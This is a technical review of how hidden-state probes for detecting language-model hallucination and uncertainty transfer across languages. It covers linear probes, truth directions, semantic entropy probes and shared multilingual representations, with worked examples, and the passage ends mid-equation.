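# Cross-lingual transfer of hidden-state probes for hallucination and uncertainty

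## Hidden-state probes and transfer between languages

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a language model's answer is wrong or uncertain from the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It needs almost no extra compute, since the model produces those numbers anyway. Researchers have trained most such probes on English questions and answers, but multilingual models answer in dozens of languages, and a probe trained only in English may not detect errors in Hindi or Japanese. Good transfer would suggest that the model encodes something about its own reliability in a form that languages share. Without it, researchers would have to collect labelled errors in each language.

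### Hidden states

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two open models common in this work, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama and 36 in Qwen. A layer adds to a vector instead of replacing it. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, write the step as

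h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + g_ℓ( h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1) )

where h(t, ℓ) is the vector for token t after layer ℓ, and g_ℓ is whatever layer ℓ computes. Researchers call that vector the hidden state, or the activation, and the running sum from layer to layer the residual stream. Because layers only add, neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. The function g_ℓ takes in tokens 1 to t and never a later one, so only the last token of a text has a hidden state that can reflect the whole text. For that reason probes usually take the hidden state of a last token.

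### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state h by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

z = v·h + b,  p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector v holds the weights, b is the constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The weights v also define a direction in activation space. The value z increases as h lies further along that direction, and b sets how far along it h must lie for p to exceed 0.5.

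Logistic regression is the usual way to find v and b. The researcher lets the model answer a few thousand questions, labels each answer y = 1 if it is right and y = 0 if it is wrong, and stores the hidden state. The fitting procedure then looks for the weights that make the average of

−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

as small as possible. A correct answer with p = 0.9 costs 0.11, and one with p = 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate the sum. The language model itself stays unchanged. The label need not be correctness: some probes predict semantic entropy, the spread of a model's sampled answers over distinct meanings.

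With thousands of weights and only thousands of examples, a probe can easily fit noise, so Kyriakou and colleagues penalise large weights. They also rescale every coordinate to mean zero and unit variance. They compute the means and variances on the training language and apply the same rescaling to every other language, so nothing about the new language enters the probe. To choose a layer, *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data into model outputs, trains one probe per layer and keeps the one that best ranks a set of development examples. Kyriakou and colleagues instead let the probe learn a weighted average of all layers.

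A successful probe shows that a flat boundary separates right from wrong answers at the probed layer, but the model may not use the probe's direction, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out.

Some detectors in the transfer literature are nonlinear. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) use a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) feed a three-layer network with summary features, such as how much the hidden state changes between layers and how probable each generated token was. If such a detector fails in a new language, the failure may lie in the features or the network, and a linear probe on the raw hidden states might still have worked. The extra capacity seems to help little. In *Does the Truthfulness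 Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) compared linear and one-hidden-layer probes on Hindi, English and mixed Hindi-English text. The networks rarely improved much on the linear probes and sometimes did far worse, probably because they overfitted the rarer class.

### Where probing for truth came from

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 true and false English sentences on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. They ran each sentence through a language model and trained a small neural network on the hidden states. Each time, they trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. At the best layer, it labelled 71% of sentences correctly for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, where guessing would give about 50%. The same network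 trained on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached 54%, so the wording alone does not explain the result.

Other researchers soon found that these classifiers failed on sentences containing "not". A classifier that accepts "The city of Paris is in France" but misjudges the negated version may be tracking how closely Paris and France are associated rather than whether the sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, addressed that objection with linear probes and very simple sentences. In the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") correctly labelled over 95% of statements about the meaning of Spanish words. The two sets of sentences have little in common apart from being true or false. To test whether plausibility could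 explain this result, Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where the true sentences are the unlikely ones.

Marks and Tegmark also tried a simpler method than logistic regression. They subtracted the average hidden state of the false sentences from the average of the true ones and used the difference as v. In the larger models this was about as accurate. It also had more influence on the model. When they added the difference vector to the hidden states of the 13-billion-parameter model, it judged false statements to be closer to true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements as it treats true ones, the vector from sentences about cities scored 0.77, while the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13. A direction that separates true statements from false ones in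 this way is called a truth direction.

Researchers still disagree about how much of this concerns truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. If so, a probe would miss a falsehood that the model had learned well. Both founding studies used English sentences. Azaria and Mitchell wrote in 2023 that they believed the method would transfer from one language to another, but they left testing this to future work.

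### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" in two senses. In the factual sense, it means a wrong answer stated confidently. Datta and colleagues give the example of a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model that correctly names Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German but answers Albemarle in Hindi. In practice, they label each answer only by whether it matches the reference, so confident and hesitant wrong answers get the same label.

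In the faithfulness sense, a hallucination is an answer that a supplied text does not support. Azaria and Mitchell note that a fact added to a summary but missing from the article counts as a hallucination even if it is true. Singh uses this sense, giving the model a passage and a question and counting its answer as faithful if its words overlap enough with the reference answer. Factual tasks test the model's stored knowledge rather than its use of a supplied text, so a probe that transfers well on factual tasks may not do so on faithfulness tasks, or vice versa.

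### Scoring a probe

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a probe gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one (0.6 falls below 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

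AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four leaves it at 0.75. Accuracy at a fixed threshold also depends on their values. If every score above 0.5 means "correct", three of the four answers are classified properly with the original scores. With the halved scores, every answer is classified as wrong, which is right for only two. Azaria and Mitchell had this problem when they went from their own sentences to 245 generated by OPT-6.7b. The classifier on layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64% at the threshold of 0.5, because it scored too many sentences as true. After they set the threshold on a held-out part of the new sentences, at 0.88 on average, accuracy rose to 71%. Both sets of sentences were in English, but a change of language can shift scores in the same way. If a probe's only fault in a new language is a wrong constant b, its AUROC there is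 unaffected.

Accuracy is also misleading when one class is rare. In Singh's data, Mistral-7B gives faithful answers to fewer than 1% of the Hindi questions, so a detector that flags every answer would be over 99% accurate without distinguishing faithful answers from unfaithful ones.

Reading p as a probability requires calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, usually ten. The gap in each bin is the difference between average confidence and the share correct, and ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a bin holds 100 answers with confidence near 0.8 and 60 are correct, its gap is about 0.2. The Brier score is the average squared difference between p and the label y. It is 0.175 for the four answers above and 0.231 for the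 halved scores. Lower is better on both measures.

A low ECE does not by itself show that a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones. A probe that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, would have an ECE near zero but could not do this. Kyriakou and colleagues included a similar baseline that used only the accuracy in the training data. On one dataset, the baseline had a better ECE than their trained probe tested in the language it was trained on (0.04 against 0.12), but a worse AUROC (0.50 against 0.82).

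### Before the answer and after it

The last query token is the final token of the prompt, before the model generates anything. Its hidden state can reflect how hard the question is or how familiar its subject is, but it cannot contain the particular answer that follows. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes at this position to predict success on trivia questions, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other knowledge datasets. Where models replied "I don't know", the reply correlated strongly with the probe score.

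A probe at this position can also rely on superficial cues such as prompt length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. Reliance on length is a particular concern for transfer because tokenizers split Bengali and Urdu into more tokens than English. A probe that had learned from English to associate long prompts with failure would overestimate the chance of failure on ordinary questions in those languages.

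The hidden state at the last answer token can also reflect the content of the generated answer, which usually improves the probe's performance. Kyriakou and colleagues trained French probes on Qwen3 8B and tested them in French on two sets of questions, MKQA (questions people had typed into a search engine) and Global-MMLU (exam questions). Moving from the last query token to the last answer token raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.82 on MKQA and from 0.71 to 0.78 on Global-MMLU. However, a probe at the last answer token can give a warning only once the answer is complete. Datta and colleagues use the first generated token, which lies between these two positions.

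### Three ways to train, and why transfer matters

An in-language probe is trained and tested on the same language. Zero-shot transfer means using a probe on a target language without training it on any labelled examples from that language. Pooled training means training one probe on labelled examples from several languages, including the target. The names vary between papers. Kyriakou and colleagues call the in-language probe the "oracle", and Datta and colleagues call pooled training "multilingual".

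A zero-shot score is hard to interpret without the in-language score. Suppose a probe trained on English reaches an AUROC of 0.65 on Bengali. If a probe trained on Bengali reaches 0.80, the Bengali hidden states contain useful information, and the English-trained probe misses much of it. If the Bengali-trained probe reaches only 0.66, transfer is almost complete, and the hidden states contain little that a linear probe can use. Zero-shot probes occasionally beat in-language probes, which may have had few errors to learn from, so the in-language score is not a strict upper limit.

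Suppose a probe trained on pooled English and Bengali labels reaches 0.79 on Bengali. Then one set of weights can work for both languages, but English labels alone were not enough to find it. This is limited evidence for a shared signal, because a probe with 4,096 weights can combine a direction that works for English with a different one that works for Bengali. The result also doesn't show that the probe would work for a third language without labels.

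Zero-shot transfer would be most valuable in the languages where models fail most. These are generally languages other than English, as Datta and colleagues found for Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. In Singh's data, Llama 3.1 8B gives faithful answers to 86.4% of English questions and 24.2% of Hindi ones, though the Hindi set includes questions from a second source with no English counterpart, which may account for part of the drop. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) found smaller differences with a professionally translated test of common misconceptions. Six instruction-tuned models averaged 76.5% truthful answers in English, 72.2% in Spanish and 55.1% in Basque.

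Labelled errors are scarcest in the same languages. Datta and colleagues translated their own factual questions because they knew of no comparable multilingual benchmark. Alansari and colleagues knew of only one Arabic dataset for detecting hallucinations in generated answers, from which they got 621 training examples. Automatic labelling only partly helps. When Kyriakou and colleagues checked their automatic judge against native speakers, it recognised 86% of the correct answers in English and 62% in Japanese, so a probe trained on Japanese would also learn from noisier labels.

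## What the probe is trained to predict

A probe learns to predict its training labels, and researchers who look for hallucinations in hidden states have used at least four kinds: whether a written statement is true, whether the model's own answer is right, whether the question is answerable, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. These labels overlap, since a model that gives a different answer each time is often wrong, but they differ in how they carry over to another language.

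The Irion County question from Datta and colleagues shows how. In Bengali, the model answered Harbor Beach instead of Mertzon.

| Target | Label in English | Label in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the statement "The capital of Irion County is Mertzon" | true | true |
| Answerability of the question "What is the capital of Irion County?" | answerable | answerable |
| Correctness of the model's own answer | right (Mertzon) | wrong (Harbor Beach) |
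| Semantic entropy of the model's answers | depends on its English answers | depends on its Bengali answers |

### The truth of a statement

Marks and Tegmark supplied the sentences themselves, as did Azaria and Mitchell in their main experiments. The label of such a sentence depends only on whether it is true, so it is the same for every model. A faithful translation also keeps the label, so a researcher can label a set of English statements once and reuse the labels for the translations.

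The translation has to be faithful. When Datta and colleagues tested translation systems for Hindi, some turned the company name "Future Shop" into a phrase meaning "shop of the future", and "Spectre" into a word for ghosts. They chose GPT-4o-mini, which handled names better, and checked 50 question-answer pairs for each language and type of fact. Between 80% and 96% of the translations were correct, and most of the errors were typos or variant spellings of names. Alansari and colleagues dropped 45 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because they did not translate clearly into Arabic or lost their point.

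Even when a statement keeps its truth label in translation, the model may represent it differently. Suppose a model has learned from Hindi text that the capital of Irion County is Albemarle. Its hidden states may then represent the true Hindi sentence naming Mertzon as the capital in the same way as false sentences. A probe that perfectly detects what the model treats as true would misclassify this sentence. Poor transfer of a truth probe can therefore come from gaps in the model's knowledge as well as from a change in how the model encodes truth. Testing only on facts that the model gets right in both languages would help separate these two causes.

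### The correctness of the model's own answer

A correctness label describes a model's answer, so it can change with the model and with the language. On all 2,500 of Datta and colleagues' questions about capitals, the same LLaMA model was 86% accurate in English and about 44% accurate in Hindi. At least 42% of the questions (86 minus 44) must therefore have different labels in the two languages, so copying the English labels onto the Hindi questions would mislabel at least that many. The share could be as high as 70% if the two sets of correctly answered questions overlap as little as possible.

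Correctness labels can't safely be copied from one language to another, even when the model is equally accurate in both. In the experiments of Kyriakou and colleagues, Qwen3 8B answered 18% of the MKQA questions correctly in French and 18% in Spanish. It may have answered the same questions correctly in both languages, or entirely different ones, in which case 36% of the labels would differ. Researchers who want correctness labels in a new language have to generate the model's answers in that language and judge them, as both Kyriakou and colleagues and Alansari and colleagues did.

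The method of judging answers also has to work in that language. An earlier English detector compared answers with references using BLEURT, an automatic score of text similarity. Alansari and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o because BLEURT, trained mostly on English, performs poorly on Arabic. Datta and colleagues count a short answer as correct if it contains the reference answer. They checked this rule by hand and found it accurate in over 95% of English cases and over 88% of cases in the other languages.

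Such errors lower a probe's measured AUROC even if the probe is just as good. Suppose 5% of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, 15% of those labelled wrong are correct, and these mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores. The AUROC's margin above 0.5, the value for random guessing, is then multiplied by 1 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.8. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.74. Label errors alone could therefore cause a drop of that size between English and another language.

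### Whether the question is answerable

Researchers use "answerable" in two ways. In the first, it describes the question itself. For example, a question about what a nonexistent person is famous for has no correct answer. This label stays the same when the question is translated, as a truth label does. In the second, a question is answerable if a particular model can answer it correctly, which may depend on the language of the question.

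In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters questions of the form "Who is X? Answer in one sentence". The names covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names in each category. A linear probe on activations from before the answer separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Simple measures of activation concentration also separated famous names from real but obscure ones, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. A question about an obscure athlete does have an answer, so the activations seem to reflect whether the model is familiar with the name rather than whether an answer exists.

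A model could be familiar with a name and still get facts about the person wrong. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete and used a strict judge that required all five to be correct. The smallest model passed for none of the 42 famous athletes and the largest for 19. Under a more lenient judge, they passed for 6 and 33. Among 2,520 answers about athletes, an audit found only two refusals and one hedged reply. A probe trained to tell famous names from invented ones would miss most errors about famous people if it were used to catch wrong answers. Among the famous athletes, no measure of the activations separated right from wrong answers consistently across the four models.

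Brzezinka also found that transfer depended on the wording of the question. Polish uses one question word for people and another for places, and probes trained on people did much worse on cities. When the questions about writers and cities both began "What do you know about", transfer to cities rose to between 0.999 and 1.000. Wording had this effect within one language, and translation changes every word of a prompt, so a drop between languages doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents familiarity differently in each.

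*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) tested how well probes that predict whether a question falls within a model's knowledge transfer between languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. Probes trained on languages with plenty of training text were the most accurate in their own language but transferred poorly to languages with little. Probes trained on Khmer lost the least accuracy relative to their score in Khmer, which may be partly because a probe with a lower score in its own language has less room to drop in others. The pattern held in Llama and Qwen models from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

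### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer text, but entropy computed directly from these probabilities mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If it gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is still 0.94, although the model now puts 90% of its probability on Paris. Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing before computing the entropy, which gives 0.33 in the second case.

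The calculation starts with sampling, in which the model answers the question several times. It picks its words partly at random, so less likely answers also appear.

The next step is to sort the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning a reader could infer either from the other. Kuhn and colleagues use DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that classifies pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither, to judge this. They run it in both directions and add the question to each answer, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim. An answer joins an existing cluster if it matches a member, and otherwise starts a new one. They checked the classifier against hand labels for 300 generated answers, and it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied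 passages.

The last step is the entropy itself:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the probability of cluster k, and the sum runs over all clusters. With natural logarithms, the entropy is in nats. The simplest estimate of p_k is the share of sampled answers in cluster k, which gives discrete semantic entropy.

Take ten sampled answers to the Irion County question in each language, with invented counts. In English, eight answers name Mertzon and two name another town:

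H = −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats

In Bengali, the answers name four towns, with counts of 4, 3, 2 and 1:

H = −(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28 nats

Ten answers with the same meaning would give a semantic entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give log 10, or 2.30. The question and the true answer are the same in both languages, but the entropy is more than twice as high in Bengali because the model's answers vary more. Researchers therefore have to measure semantic entropy separately in each language, as they do for correctness.

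Unlike correctness, entropy requires no reference answer. That makes it much easier to label, but it also means that entropy can be low when the model is wrong. If all ten Bengali answers were Harbor Beach, H would be 0. In the English example, H would be 0.50 whether eight of the answers were Mertzon or only two were.

Ten samples also give a biased estimate. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that discrete semantic entropy is too low at the usual sample sizes, since a small sample misses rare meanings. A standard statistical approximation for the average shortfall is (K − 1)/2N, where K is the number of possible meanings and N the number of samples. With ten samples, that is 0.05 nats for two meanings and 0.15 for four. If the model's answers range more widely in Bengali than in English, ten samples will tend to understate the difference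 between the languages. Entropies from separate studies may also not be comparable, because implementations vary. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, weights sampled answers by likelihood and uses a different entailment model from some earlier work.

Sampled entropy seems to carry information about errors outside English. In the Polish experiment, Brzezinka computed it from five answers per athlete, and it separated correct from incorrect answers about famous athletes with an AUROC of up to 0.87. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) sampled 20 answers per question from six models, in English and Chinese. Their entropy predicted whether the model's most likely answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.81. In the eight model-language combinations that also had a hidden-state probe, entropy scored 0.73 to 0.81 and the probe 0.58 to 0.72. However, a baseline based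 on item difficulty reached 0.73 to 0.75 in Chinese, against 0.60 to 0.61 in English, so entropy may predict errors in Chinese partly because it reflects which questions are hard.

### Training a probe on entropy

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains linear probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer's hidden states. This avoids sampling ten answers to each new question, which takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. Sampling is needed only once, to make the training labels.

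For each training question, they had the model write its most likely answer and stored a hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers, clustered them and computed the discrete entropy. They turned the entropy into a binary label to compare the result with correctness probes, which predict a yes-or-no label.

To do this, Kossen and colleagues needed a threshold that splits the training questions into a low-entropy group and a high-entropy group. They chose the threshold that minimises the total squared distance between each question's entropy and its group's average. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 1.28 and 1.61. A split between 0.50 and 1.28 gives a total of 0.18, and the next best, between 0.33 and 0.50, gives 0.70. The threshold would therefore fall between 0.50 and 1.28, so the Irion County question would count as low-entropy in English and high-entropy in Bengali.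 Logistic regression then finds the weights, as it does for a correctness probe.

A threshold that puts equal numbers of questions in each group worked almost as well. But the choice of threshold matters across languages, because splitting each language at its own median would label half of the questions high-entropy in both English and Bengali, no matter how much less certain the model was in Bengali.

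All the questions were in English and came from four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions (search-engine queries) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). Kossen and colleagues collected answers of about 15 characters from Llama-2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, and answers of about 100 characters from Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B. They trained the probes on 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for long ones. They tested hidden states from every layer at two positions, the last query token and the last answer token.

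With short answers, probes at the last answer token distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on model and dataset. Scores generally rose towards the later layers. Probes at the last query token scored only slightly lower. With long answers, the best layers were more often in the middle of the network. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mainly serve to predict the next word, which in a full sentence often depends more on grammar than on the answer's content.

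Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. On BioASQ, even early layers of Llama-2 7B gave a very high AUROC, but a probe could score well there by recognising the type of question. Many BioASQ questions have yes-or-no answers, whose entropy is low because there are few possible meanings. A second experiment gives better evidence that the probes follow the model's uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, the average entropy of its answers fell from 1.84 to 0.50 and its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy also fell, although none of its training examples had included such a passage.

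The best layers for predicting entropy often differed from the best layers for predicting correctness. For their summary results, Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, using the five that worked best for each kind of probe. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, they chose layers 28 to 32 for entropy and 12 to 16 for correctness. In Llama-3 70B, which has 80, they chose 76 to 80 for entropy and 31 to 35 for correctness. In Phi-3 Mini, the entropy layers were slightly earlier than the correctness layers. Earlier studies reviewed by Kyriakou and colleagues found that the layers nearest the input and output are more language-specific, so the layers that give the best entropy probe in English may be a poor choice for a probe meant to work in Bengali.

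### Entropy or correctness as the training label

A semantic entropy probe can also detect hallucinations, if one treats high predicted entropy as a sign of error. Kossen and colleagues compared these probes with accuracy probes, which are trained directly on correctness. On the dataset that supplied the training examples, the two did about equally well. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.02 in favour of the accuracy probes to 0.03 in favour of the entropy probes.

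The gap widened when probes trained on one dataset were tested on the others. The entropy probes did better in every model, by 0.105 in Mistral 7B, 0.099 in Phi-3 Mini, 0.077 in Llama-2 7B and 0.062 in Llama-3 70B. The entropy probes still did worse than sampled semantic entropy.

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. Entropy is a property of the model itself, so the model's hidden states may encode it more directly than correctness, which depends on an outside reference that can be noisy. Alternatively, a correctness probe may learn features that predict errors only in its training data, such as a topic on which the model does badly. In support of the first explanation, they report that probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness. The yes-or-no questions in BioASQ weaken this argument, because with these questions entropy can also be easier to predict for superficial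 reasons.

Results on newer models are less favourable, at least on familiar data. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of probe on the last query token in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral). They used TriviaQA, BioASQ and a set of medical exam questions. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the four models.

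| Dataset | Entropy probe | Correctness probe | Sampled semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.826 |
| BioASQ | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| MedicalQA | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.702 |

The correctness probe did better in nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the three exceptions were all on BioASQ. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of the differences are within the margin of error. Phillips and colleagues always trained and tested on the same dataset, so their results do not contradict the advantage that entropy probes had on datasets they were not trained on.

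Their more important finding is that a correctness probe can help identify some confident errors that sampled entropy misses. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, a substantial share of questions had an entropy close to zero, including some that the model answered wrongly. Sampled entropy cannot rank answers that all score zero, but the correctness probe gave them a range of scores, which were often worse for wrong answers. Combining the two probes raised AUROC on TriviaQA above the better single probe's in all four models, by 0.006 to 0.038. If a model repeats the same wrong answer in Hindi every time, an entropy probe will miss the error even if it transfers perfectly.

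Later research has used both kinds of label. *SEReDeEP* (2025) builds semantic entropy probes into a detector for models that answer from retrieved documents. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025), who include several of the researchers behind the original entropy probes, trained probes to predict whether long answers are factual. These probes performed about as well as methods that sample many answers, in models with up to 405 billion parameters, and also worked on text from other models. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues trained a small transformer on correctness labels, using the activations of all layers at once. They report that it beats semantic entropy probes on questions from outside the training domains. Their detector differs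 from an entropy probe in both label and architecture, so the comparison does not show which label is better. It does suggest that a detector trained on correctness can work on new data.

### The missing test across languages

No one appears to have published a test of a semantic entropy probe in a language other than the one it was trained on. Kyriakou et al. and Alansari et al. transferred detectors between languages but trained them to predict correctness. Brzezinka and *Knowing Without Naming* measured entropy in languages other than English, but by sampling answers rather than using a probe.

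Entropy probes have worked on unfamiliar datasets, which is weak evidence that they would also transfer between languages. A new dataset has different topics and question styles but is still in English, whereas a new language changes the tokens throughout the prompt and usually lowers the model's accuracy.

In a direct test, the researcher would sample ten answers to each of a set of English questions, compute the entropies, fix a threshold and train a probe at every layer. The model would then answer the same questions in Bengali, once to supply a hidden state and a correctness label, and ten more times to supply an entropy. The researcher would score the English probe, without retraining it, on how well it predicts high entropy in Bengali, using the English threshold, and on how well it predicts wrong answers in Bengali. The clustering would have to be reliable in Bengali, because an entailment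 model that fails to match two spellings of the same town would raise the measured entropy even when the answers agree.

Both scores are necessary because a probe can do well on one and badly on the other, and the score for errors alone would not show why. If the probe predicts Bengali entropy well but Bengali errors badly, it has transferred, but entropy itself is a poor signal of errors in Bengali, probably because the model often repeats the same wrong answer. The AUROC of sampled Bengali entropy for detecting errors would confirm this. If it is only 0.65, even a very good entropy probe will probably not do much better. If instead the probe predicts errors but not entropy, it is probably relying on something else that correlates with errors in both languages, such as how obscure the question's subject is.

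The test should also include an entropy probe trained on Bengali, as the in-language standard. This probe would be relatively easy to make because it needs no answer key. With 2,000 questions, as in the English short-answer experiments, it would take 20,000 sampled answers. For a language with few labelled errors but a reliable way to cluster answers, training an entropy probe directly may be more practical than transferring one from English.

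## Truth directions shared across languages

An English-trained probe can work in Bengali only if the model represents the two languages similarly at the layer the probe reads. Studies of multilingual models suggest that such similarity is most likely in the middle layers.

### Shared middle layers

A model's first layers receive tokens that mostly belong to one language, and its last layers have to select a token in one language. The middle layers are less tied to particular words. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* tests a 2024 account in which the early layers process a prompt in its own language, the middle layers work in English or another language that dominated the training data, and the late layers convert the result back. On this account, the vectors for "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch translation start out very different, become similar in the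 middle layers, and diverge again near the output.

Researchers disagree about whether the shared middle layers are centred on English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that they are. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B, Gemma 2 27B and Aya 23 35B with the logit lens. A model normally applies its output matrix only to the last layer's hidden state, to predict the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's hidden state and shows the token that scores highest. While Llama was writing a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the lens showed the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced the French ones. It did not show English equivalents first for small grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

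Schut and colleagues then had each model generate 720 sentences and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the earlier layers. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya, a model trained on 23 languages. The Mandarin figures are the clearest because Dutch, French and German share some spellings with English, and the lens cannot distinguish Dutch "water" from English "water".

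The lens can only return tokens, and every content word belongs to some language, so a language-neutral concept might come out as English simply because English tokens were the most common in training. This weakens the lens as evidence for an English-centred space. A steering experiment avoids this problem. A steering vector is a difference between hidden states, such as the state for "love" minus the state for "hate". Researchers add it during generation to push the text towards a topic. Schut and colleagues built such vectors for 72 target words, using sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They counted steering as successful if the target word appeared and the text stayed coherent. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with vectors built from the language the model was writing in. In a fully neutral space, the source language should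 make little difference. However, English vectors might also work better because the models represent English sentences more precisely, which would not require the space to be English-centred.

Earlier work on single next tokens supported the language-neutral reading, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. One of their own experiments is compatible with both. They supposed that the hidden state for a fact is the sum of a part for its content and a part for its language:

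h("capital of Canada") = h_Ottawa + h_English

h("hoofdstad van Canada") = h_Ottawa + h_Dutch

If this is right, a weighted average of the two hidden states keeps the Ottawa part intact and blends only the language parts. When Schut and colleagues fed such averages back into the models, accuracy was generally between that of the two languages, and the models tended to answer in English.

Under both readings, a fact should have a shared representation across languages in the middle layers, which a probe needs in order to transfer. English should be an especially good source language for labels if the space is centred on English, but any language the model handles well should work if the space is neutral.

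Even in the shared layers, a linear classifier can identify the language of a sentence from a model's hidden states. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained such classifiers on the hidden state of each sentence's last token. They did this at every layer of six models, using 5,000 training sentences each in English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. Accuracy was close to chance (20%) before the first layer, but after it the average was above 90% in every model. Averaged over all layers, accuracy was between 93% and 96% in five of the models and 85.5% in GPT-OSS-20B, where it fell to 59% for Chinese sentences at the last layer.

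A vector with thousands of coordinates can encode both a fact and its language, so this finding does not contradict the evidence for shared layers. In the simplest case the two just add up:

h = m + τ·t + ℓ

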